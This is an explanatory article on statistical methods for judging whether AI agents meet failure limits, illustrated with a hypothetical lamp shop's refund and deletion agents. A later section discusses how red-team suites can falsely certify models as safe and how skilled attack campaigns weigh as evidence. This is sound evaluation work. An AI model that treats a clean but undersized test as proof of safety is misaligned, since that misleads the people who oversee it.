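| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on pass^20. If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it resembles Agent A much more than Agent B. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so it had both successes and failures on more than three-quarters of them. All three models would meet a threshold of 50% average success, but only Claude Opus 5 would meet a threshold of 40% on pass^20.

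Success rates also vary by kind of work, which the overall averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded in 69% of retail runs but only 8% of car insurance runs. A lamp shop should look at the retail scores, where Kimi-K3 had the highest, 82%.

An average can also rise while some tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on Thinkingbox. On 104 bank support tasks, average success rose from 48% to 62%. The measured success rate improved on 69 tasks but fell on 28. Some of these 97 changes were probably due to chance, since only 46 had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Still, a shop that checked only the average before installing an update could miss a kind of refund that the new version handles worse.

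### Choosing what the pass mark applies to

For most refunds, the average is still the right measure. The break-even limit concerns total cost, and a year's cost depends on how many refunds go wrong, not on which ones. Agents A and B would cost the shop the same if each kind of refund were equally common. If gift cards accounted for only 1% of refunds, Agent A would fail on 1% of requests and Agent B would still fail on 10%. The shop should therefore weight each task by how often customers make that request, rather than weighting all ten equally.

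Pass^k is useful when the agent repeats the same task and one failure spoils the series. Suppose the shop also has the agent update its stock list every night, and an employee checks the list after eight nights. One wrong update makes all the later ones wrong, so the relevant number is the chance that all eight updates are correct, which is pass^8.

The refund queue is different because it contains a mixture of tasks. If eight customers make requests chosen at random from the ten kinds, Agent A gets all eight right with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, the same as Agent B. Agent A's pass^8 of 90% applies only when all eight customers want the same kind of refund, perhaps because of one faulty batch of lamps. It then has a 90% chance of getting all eight right and a 10% chance of getting all eight wrong. For a mixed queue, the shop should raise the average success rate to the power k, because averaging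 the tasks' pass^k values would give too high an estimate.

A minimum for every task prevents the agent from failing the same customers every time. Agent A would fail any such minimum. But the worst result among many tasks is partly bad luck. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of 100 tasks, and each task is run ten times, there is about a 69% chance that at least one task shows seven successes or fewer. So it makes sense to set minimums for a few important tasks, chosen before the test, and to give those tasks more runs.

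None of these measures distinguishes a severe failure from an unfinished job. Suppose one agent never deletes the wrong record but hands 10% of deletion requests to an employee because it is unsure. Its pass^8 is 43%. A second agent handles every request itself but deletes the wrong record one time in a hundred. Its pass^8 is 92%, even though its rate of wrong deletions is 100 times the shop's limit. The shop should therefore count only wrong deletions against that limit, and can set a looser one for unfinished requests.

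The Thinkingbox results show why this matters even for agents with similar average success rates. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault. One category was a change to the database that went through but left it in the wrong state, for example by updating the wrong record. This accounted for 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. Given their overall success rates of 66.5% and 65.4%, that is about 0.7% of all Claude Opus 5's runs and 2.9% of GPT-5.4's. The true rates may be higher, because each failed run got only one label and most went into a category for mishandled tool errors, which can also leave wrong data behind.

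### Choosing k

For pass^k, k should be the number of times the agent will do the task before anyone checks the results. An employee reads every draft, so k is 1 and pass^k is the success rate. Someone checks the stock list after eight nights, so k is 8. The shop makes 5,000 refunds a year, or about 20 per working day. If an employee looks through them at closing time, k is 20.

If the agent succeeds with the same probability p every time and the runs are independent, a pass mark of m on pass^k requires

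p = m^(1/k).

A pass^8 of 90% therefore requires 0.9^(1/8), or 98.7% success per run.

| Pass mark on pass^k | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.1% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.80% | 99.87% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

A failure limit f becomes a pass mark of (1 − f)^k. An agent exactly at the shop's 5% refund limit has a 36% chance of getting through a 20-refund day without a mistake. The managers accepted that chance when they set the limit, even though it sounds terrible. If they instead required a 90% chance because 90% sounds reasonable, they would cut the permitted failure rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

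For deletions, a pass^8 of 90% is far too lenient, because it allows the agent to fail 1.3% of the time, about 130 times the deletion limit of 0.01%. If nobody checks the shop's 1,000 deletions until the end of the year, k is 1,000, and the limit corresponds to a pass^1000 of 90.5%. But estimating pass^1000 directly takes at least 1,000 runs of the same task, so it is simpler to state this threshold as a failure rate per deletion.

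| Kind of action | What the pass mark applies to | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | Average success | At least 80% |
| Refunds | Average success, weighted by how common each request is | At least 95% |
| Permanent deletions | Wrong deletions only | At most 0.01% |
| Nightly stock update | pass^8 | Chosen from the cost of a spoiled week |

Checking more often reduces k but doesn't make the agent more reliable. If an employee also reviewed refunds at midday, k would fall to 10, and an agent at the limit would have a 60% chance of a half-day without errors. The number of wrong refunds in a year would stay the same, but fewer would accumulate between reviews, and the shop might recover more of the money.

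### Estimating pass^k from the runs

The number of runs in the test, n, need not equal k, but it must be at least as large. Suppose the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. The usual estimate of pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with the measure itself, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them avoid both failures. The estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22.

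Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates the chance that all k runs succeed. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, it gives (8/10)^5, or 0.33, about 50% higher than the 0.22 obtained by drawing runs without replacement. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this calculation amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times in one group of five.

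An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^5 of 0.33. The shortcut gives that value only when the agent succeeds in exactly eight of ten runs, which will not happen in every test.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often, if the true rate is 80% | C(c, 5) / C(10, 5) | (c/10)^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
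| 6 | 9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all possible results, the first formula gives the correct value, 0.33, while the shortcut gives 0.41. A fifth power rises more steeply at higher success rates, so a lucky test raises the shortcut's estimate more than an equally unlucky test lowers it. On average, the shortcut therefore overestimates the agent's consistency unless its true success rate is 0% or 100%, and this error does not shrink as the shop adds more tasks.

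The unbiased estimate of pass^k can still be far off for a single task, so it is best to average it over many tasks. In this example, its standard deviation is 29 percentage points with ten runs and would still be 19 with 20 runs. The average over 100 such tasks, with ten runs each, would have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

### Applying the pass mark to a confidence bound

Suppose the agent gets the nightly stock update right in all eight test runs. The estimate of pass^8 is 100%, but an agent that succeeds only 69% of the time would also pass all eight runs one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the lower bound is therefore 69% for the success rate and 5% for pass^8. To show that the agent meets the 98.7% success rate needed for a pass^8 of 90%, the shop would need about 228 runs without a failure.

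Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual formula for standard error gives zero when every run succeeds, although this does not prove a success rate of 100%. The same caution applies to Thinkingbox's pass^20, because a task that an agent completed in all 20 runs could still have a true success rate of 86%.

The shop should therefore apply the pass mark to the lower confidence bound instead of the observed result. Suppose the threshold is "succeeds on all of 8 runs for 90% of tasks", and the shop tests ten tasks and accepts an agent that meets the standard on at least nine. An agent that would succeed in all 8 runs on only 80% of tasks then has a 38% chance of being accepted. Even if an agent succeeds in every run of all ten tasks, the lower bound is only 74%. With 100 tasks chosen at random from real requests, the agent must succeed in all 8 runs on at least 96 for the lower bound to exceed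 90%.

This makes it harder for good agents to pass. An agent whose true figure is 93% would have only a 16% chance of reaching 96 out of 100, though testing it on more tasks would improve its chances. For permanent deletions, the shop should accept the risk of rejecting a good agent, because the customer bears much of the harm if a bad one passes. For drafts, where a mistake costs $5 on average, the managers could reasonably settle for 80% confidence or use the observed average while an employee continues to check the work.

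### How the required level changes the verdict

An agent can appear capable of much shorter tasks when the evaluator demands a higher success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures task length by how long the work would take a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of success is at least 16 hours. At 80% success, it is about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but it is at least five to one. Both figures are averages over tasks of similar length, so they don't show whether the agent would complete the same task every time. A company that needs 95% success should expect the agent to be limited to even shorter tasks.

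The rule for calling a single run a success has a similar effect. Thinkingbox counts a run as successful only if it passes every check, so an agent that makes the right refund but also changes another customer's record fails. Other tests give partial credit and count any run above a certain score as a success. Suppose one agent scores 0.85 in every run, while another scores 1.0 in 80% of runs and 0.2 in the rest. With a cut-off of 0.8, the first agent succeeds in every run and the second in 80% of runs. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 reduces the first agent's success rate to zero and leaves the second's at 80%.

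Neither cut-off is right in general. If the missing 0.15 is for an unfriendly tone, the first agent is better, but if it is for refunding the wrong customer, nobody should use that agent. Before seeing the scores, the shop should decide which faults make a run a failure. Repeating the analysis with a few other cut-offs would show whether the choice between agents depends on the cut-off.

### Measuring consistency separately from success

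Rabanser and colleagues measured whether an agent's runs agree with each other, regardless of how often they succeed. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. They ran each agent five times on every task, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

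For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, their measure of outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

The formula starts from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on a task scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The researchers average the scores over all tasks.

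An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency. Its designers chose this so that the score would separate unpredictability from lack of ability. They argue that an agent with 60% success is far easier to manage if it always succeeds on the same tasks. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund for one customer and denies it to another in the same circumstances could damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. They also argue that capability alone makes an agent reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect, which current agents are far from reaching.

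These are good reasons to report the measure, but not to use it alone as a pass mark. An agent that fails every refund would pass. If an agent improved from 10% to 50% success on every task, its score would fall from 0.64 to 0. Alongside average success, the measure helps separate the two refund agents, because Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.64.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because five runs cannot divide evenly into successes and failures, and sometimes all five agree by luck. In general, the measured score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/5 on average, where p is now the true success rate. Replacing a measured score S with (5S − 1)/4 removes the bias, although the corrected score for a single task can be negative.

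Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, the researchers' overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even as accuracy climbed. They suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behavior easier, but do not rule out other explanations. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but varied the order. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

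Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Part of the difference may also come from the measure, which gives a high score to a weak model that reliably fails. The researchers also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed every time.

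The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do, and only 26 airline tasks. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and another might behave differently. They also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Their safety results still matter to the shop, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The researchers recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent goes into service, but let each organisation choose the numbers.

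Anyone who does set a minimum should also state the formula, because Princeton University's *Methodology*, another page on the project's website, gives a different one from the paper. It divides the variance between runs by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25. With that formula, any task with both successes and failures scores 0, so the overall score is the share of tasks on which all the runs agree. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 with the paper's formula and 0 with the website's. The published paper thanks four readers for finding a mistake in an earlier draft's consistency calculation, and the website's formula may be that mistake.

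## How many runs show that an agent meets the limit

The simplest way to show that an agent meets a failure limit is a zero-failure test. The shop sets the number of runs in advance, and the agent passes only if none of them fails.

### The zero-failure test

If an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The shop wants this probability to be small for every agent that fails too often. An agent exactly at the limit is the hardest of these to catch, because worse agents pass less often. The shop therefore sets p equal to the limit and chooses n so that

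(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For the 5% refund limit, this is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so the shop needs 59 runs.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The number of runs is therefore about 3/p, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure limit | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Rule of three | The shop's use |
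|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 15 | Drafts |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | Refunds |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | Permanent deletions |

The shop can easily make 14 draft runs and 59 refund runs. The deletion test is much harder because it needs 29,956 requests, about as many as the shop's customers make in 30 years.

Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives the highest rate that the shop can't rule out after n clean runs, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten clean runs, this is 25.9%, which is too high even for drafts.

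Common advice on testing agents calls for far fewer runs than the table does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times, and requires every run to succeed if the task is safety-critical. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends ten runs with at least nine successes for ordinary cases, and 50 runs without a failure for high-risk ones, such as those involving personal data. But nine successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, and 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a rate as high as 5.8%. An agent that deletes the wrong record once in 1,000 requests, ten times the shop's limit, would pass the 50-run test 95% of the time. These tests will catch an agent that is plainly broken, which may be all a programmer wants after a small change.

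### Allowing a few failures

A zero-failure test can also reject a good agent. Suppose the shop's agent really gets only 1% of refunds wrong, a fifth of what the limit allows. It has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, so the shop would reject it 45% of the time.

The shop can reduce this risk by making more runs and allowing a few failures among them. The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

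Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

With k = 0, only (1 − p)^n remains on the left, as in the zero-failure test. The agent passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. One failure in 59 runs gives a bound of 7.8%, which is too high for refunds, while one failure in 93 runs gives a bound just under 5%.

The shop could use any of the following plans for refunds. Under each plan, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the plans protect customers about equally well. They differ in how often a better agent passes.

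| Runs | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 98% | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 153 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 63% | 32% |

To choose a plan, the shop needs a rough estimate of the agent's failure rate and of what a wrong rejection would cost. Suppose a small pilot, separate from the test, suggests a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate the agent earns the shop $1.60 per refund after losses, or $8,000 a year, so a rejection that delays the launch by a month costs about $670. If each run costs $2, the expected cost of runs and delay together is $416 for the 59-run plan, $345 for 93 runs, $334 for 124 and $352 for 153. The 124-run plan is therefore the cheapest, but only by $11. If each run cost $10, the 59-run plan, which allows no failures, would be the cheapest. If the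 pilot suggested a failure rate of 3%, the shop would do better to improve the agent first, because the agent would fail even the largest test two times out of three.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper-Pearson bound to decide whether a buyer should accept control software whose inner workings the seller keeps secret. They tested the software on simulated robots, with 10,000 runs per condition, and required a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. One controller failed in 4.6% of its runs but did not pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. At 90% confidence, the shop's four plans would need only 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs.

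The bound was that high partly because the researchers tested the controller under nine levels of noise. Nine tests give a bad controller nine chances to pass by luck, so they made each test stricter to keep the total risk of that at 10%. If they had run only one test, the same 460 failures would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed.

### Looking early and retaking the test

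People naturally look at the results while a test is running, and stopping early to reject the agent does no harm. If the plan allows one failure, the agent fails the test at the second, and the shop can skip the remaining runs.

Stopping or extending a test in order to accept the agent, however, makes a wrong acceptance more likely. Suppose the agent fails once in the 59-run test. One failure in 93 runs would be a pass, so the shop adds 34 more. After a second failure it extends the test to 124 runs, and after a third, to 153. Each plan alone would accept an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time with a probability of at most 5%, but with four chances to pass, that agent is accepted almost 11% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a team watches a reliability dashboard and stops when the figures first look good. The usual bounds are valid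 only if the number of runs does not depend on the results.

Retaking the whole test is worse. An agent that fails exactly 5% of runs has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-run test. If it takes the test five times, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once, and with enough attempts a pass is almost certain. The shop can correct for this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and making each one stricter. If it allows five, each attempt can have at most a 1% chance of accepting a bad agent, which requires 90 clean runs instead of 59.

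Small changes to the agent between attempts don't remove the problem. If five slightly different versions each fail on 5% of runs, there is also a 22% chance that at least one will pass the test. A change may be a real improvement, but the new version still needs its own full set of runs, and the shop can't count the clean runs the old version made before it failed.

Replacing individual failed runs is a less obvious way of retaking a test. It is fair if the failure had nothing to do with the agent, such as when a test machine crashed. *ThunderSync* (2026) has a good rule. Evaluators may repeat a run only after an infrastructure fault, must use the same task, and must keep every retry on record. The agent's mistakes, its refusals, and runs that use up their budget all count as failures. If a task never becomes available, the evaluation stays incomplete, so nobody can improve the score by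 leaving out the task.

*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, has a more generous rule. It allows a repeat after an empty answer, unreadable output or a timeout, but not after a valid answer that is wrong. That may be reasonable in a test of reasoning, but the shop should count all three as failures because its customers would be left waiting for an answer.

### A sequential test

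A sequential test lets the shop check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts to AI agents. The test compares how well the results fit two failure rates, one that the shop must not accept and one that it would be happy with. For refunds, these could be 5% and 1%.

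1. Before the first run, fix the two rates and set a score to 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. This is how much likelier a success is for a 1% agent than for a 5% agent.
3. After each failure, multiply the score by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Accept the agent if the score reaches 20, and reject it if the score falls to 0.1 or lower. Otherwise, make another run.

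With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 73 runs. Each failure adds about 40 runs, so the agent needs 113 with one failure and 153 with two. Two failures within the first 24 runs bring the score below 0.1, which rules the agent out.

The rule works because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. A gambler who enters a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. An agent that fails more than 5% of the time is even less likely to reach a score of 20. The shop will therefore accept an unacceptable agent at most 5% of the time, no matter how often it checks the score. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought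 Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the general form of the rule, which is to stop when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of error.

The same argument in reverse shows that the shop will reject a 1% agent at most 10% of the time. In practice such an agent passes about 95% of the time, and the test takes about 110 runs on average. A fixed plan would need more than 153 runs to do as well.

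In simulations for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a closely related test wrongly accepted an agent in at most 4.71% of cases, within the 5% allowed. Reported savings in runs vary widely. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer runs in experiments with five models, but elsewhere expects a saving of about half. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, reports savings of up to 32% for another sequential test. Sequential tests save the most runs when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad. If its true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates, the test can take many runs to reach a result, so the shop should also set a maximum number of runs. Bhardwaj calls a test that has reached neither a pass nor a fail "inconclusive". For refunds and deletions, the shop should treat that as not having passed.

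The shop can still misuse the rule by choosing the two rates after seeing some results, or by resetting the score to 1 after a bad start, which is the same as retaking the test. After a sequential test with 73 clean runs, the shop can claim only that the failure rate is below 5%, the limit it tested for. The Clopper-Pearson bound would be 4.0%, but it assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance.

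*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same betting argument to bound the combined chance of all the kinds of failure not yet seen in testing. When a new kind appears in the test, it leaves that group, so the true combined chance falls. The bound would be useful to a shop that has an employee handle every kind of refund the agent has failed on and wants to know how much risk remains.

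### The Bayesian version and earlier evidence

The tests so far limit how often a bad agent passes. The managers might rather know how likely it is that this particular agent meets the limit, given its results. A Bayesian calculation answers that question, but it needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the true failure rate is below a limit f is then

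1 − (1 − f)^(n+1).

For the refund limit, 58 clean runs bring this probability to 95%, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. With one, two or three failures, the shop needs 92, 123 or 152 runs, each also one fewer than in the corresponding test. For the deletion limit, it needs 29,955 clean runs.

According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a major attraction of the Bayesian approach is that its conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, so they remain valid whatever made the evaluator stop. But this doesn't limit how often bad agents pass. If the shop starts with 58 runs and extends the test to 92, 123 and 152 after successive failures, it has about an 11% chance of accepting an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time. A Bayesian would reply that the 95% is an average over all the agents the prior allows for, few of which fail exactly 5% of the time. That is a fair answer if the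 prior resembles the agents the shop tests. If most of the agents vendors offer it are slightly too unreliable, the shop will accept more bad ones than it expects.

A prior can also include earlier evidence, which may reduce the number of new runs needed. Suppose the agent handled 40 randomly chosen refund requests without a failure in a test last week. The shop then needs only 18 more clean runs to reach 58. Counting last week's runs is fair if the model, harness, instructions and grader haven't changed, the requests come from the same mix, and the shop counts every run it made, including failures.

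If something small has changed, the shop can give the old runs less weight. At half weight, the 40 runs count as 20, and the shop needs 38 more. The shop has to judge what weight to use, because no formula measures how much a new prompt has altered an agent. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to agents already in use, is more cautious. It uses the least favorable figures consistent with the old logs, then increases the test's own chance of error by the chance that the true figures are even worse.

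Priors are easy to abuse. If a vendor persuades the shop to count the vendor's experience with the agent as 59 clean runs, the probability that the agent meets the refund limit is above 95% before the shop runs any tests. With a prior equivalent to 100 clean runs, the agent would still pass after failing one of 20 new runs. The shop should therefore first calculate the result from the prior alone. If the agent already passes, new runs will have little influence on the decision. The shop should also repeat the calculation with a uniform prior. If the verdict changes, it depends on the earlier runs, and the shop should ask to see them.

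### What the runs have to sample

A bound applies only to the kind of work that the runs sampled. If the shop repeats the lamp refund 59 times without a failure, it has shown at 95% confidence that the agent fails on less than 5% of attempts at that task, but it has learned nothing about gift cards. If it draws 59 requests at random from the refund requests it expects to receive, runs each once, and none fail, the same bound applies to the failure rate over all refunds.

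Agent A fails every request that involves a gift card and passes all others, so it would pass all 59 runs of the lamp task. If one request in ten involves a gift card, the agent would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 59 randomly drawn requests.

A random sample can still miss rare requests. If a kind of refund makes up 1% of all requests, a random sample of 59 will include none of that kind 55% of the time. That hardly matters for the overall failure rate, but it does matter if a failure on the rare kind would be severe, as with a business customer's refund for 300 lamps. The shop should test such requests separately, with their own limit.

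In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) define the reliability of ordinary software in the same way, as an average over the inputs it receives in use. They point out that one failure shows that a program can fail, but not how often it will.

### How much a clean red-team test shows

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce something harmful. If none of their prompts succeeds, the developer may offer this as evidence that the model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the zero-failure formula to eight widely used test suites. Kaur uses the term "false certification" for cases where a model that gives harmful responses at a given rate gives none during the whole test.

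| True harm rate | False certification, 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to keep it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | about 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight suites, SafetyBench, has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the suites are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%. This comparison makes the suites look more capable than they are, because SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and does not try to provoke harmful behavior. AdvBench, one of the two most widely cited suites that do, has 520 prompts. The harm rates in the table are assumptions, so the percentages describe the tests and not any particular model.

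Kaur still sees some value in the tests, because a clean result on 520 prompts shows at 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A developer can report that bound without further testing, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent the deliberate attacks they are meant to represent.

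Kaur also shows how the number of prompts depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before the test the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts. This rises to 9,204 for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

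Better attacks can reduce the number of runs needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled tester's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list with no harmful response, if an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 0.1% of those prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one run, even if the tester sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the last. The 90% figure is hard to establish because the evaluator has to try the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

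The risk also depends on how many attempts the agent will have in use and whether it keeps its progress after a failed one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers dangerous tasks that require several steps in order. In its example, an evaluator tests each of four steps ten times and the agent never succeeds. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that 1% limit over only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

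### Where testing becomes impractical

Halving the limit doubles the number of clean runs needed, so a low enough limit requires more runs than anyone can do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the research. This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

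To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, according to GlobalSpec. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show that such cars are safe enough before they go on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the calculation behind the 8.8 billion figure, and similar ones, for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which follows from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

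More common events are much easier to test. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Thomas, 2016) quotes Peter Bishop's estimate, based on the same research, that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. Thomas added that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as often as human drivers do. Crashes are also only a partial substitute for deaths, since a car could have fewer small collisions but more fatal ones.

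The argument is older than self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it first fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough either. In one experiment they discuss, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

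Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The shop's agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because it handles about four deletions a day and many tests can run at once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can have scientific support. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that relying on standards alone may miss chances to reduce risk.

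Finding enough realistic test cases can be harder than paying for the runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would put the 29,956 deletion runs at $150,000 or more. But his 7,605 runs of simpler tasks cost $227, about three cents each, and at that price the deletion test would cost about $900. The shop would still need almost 30,000 realistic deletion requests. It receives 1,000 a year, and if a model writes variations on a few old emails, they may all leave out the same difficult case.

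The shop needs fewer test runs if it makes deletion safer. If a typical reviewer must approve each deletion, the agent's own limit is 0.1%, and 2,995 clean runs are enough. If the shop has 30 days to restore a deleted record, the limit is about 0.9%, and 332 clean runs are enough.

It can also narrow down where a failure is possible. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a program with a fault that can affect only 0.57% of inputs, about one in 176. They first prove mathematically that the other inputs are safe, then test only those that could fail, so each run is as informative as 176 random runs. At the shop, a simple program could block any deletion in which the account number differs from the one in the customer's email. If only 2% of emails lack an account number, and the program reliably prevents wrong deletions for the other 98%, the limit for the emails without a number is 0.01%/2%,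 or 0.5%. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes 598 clean runs, all on those emails.

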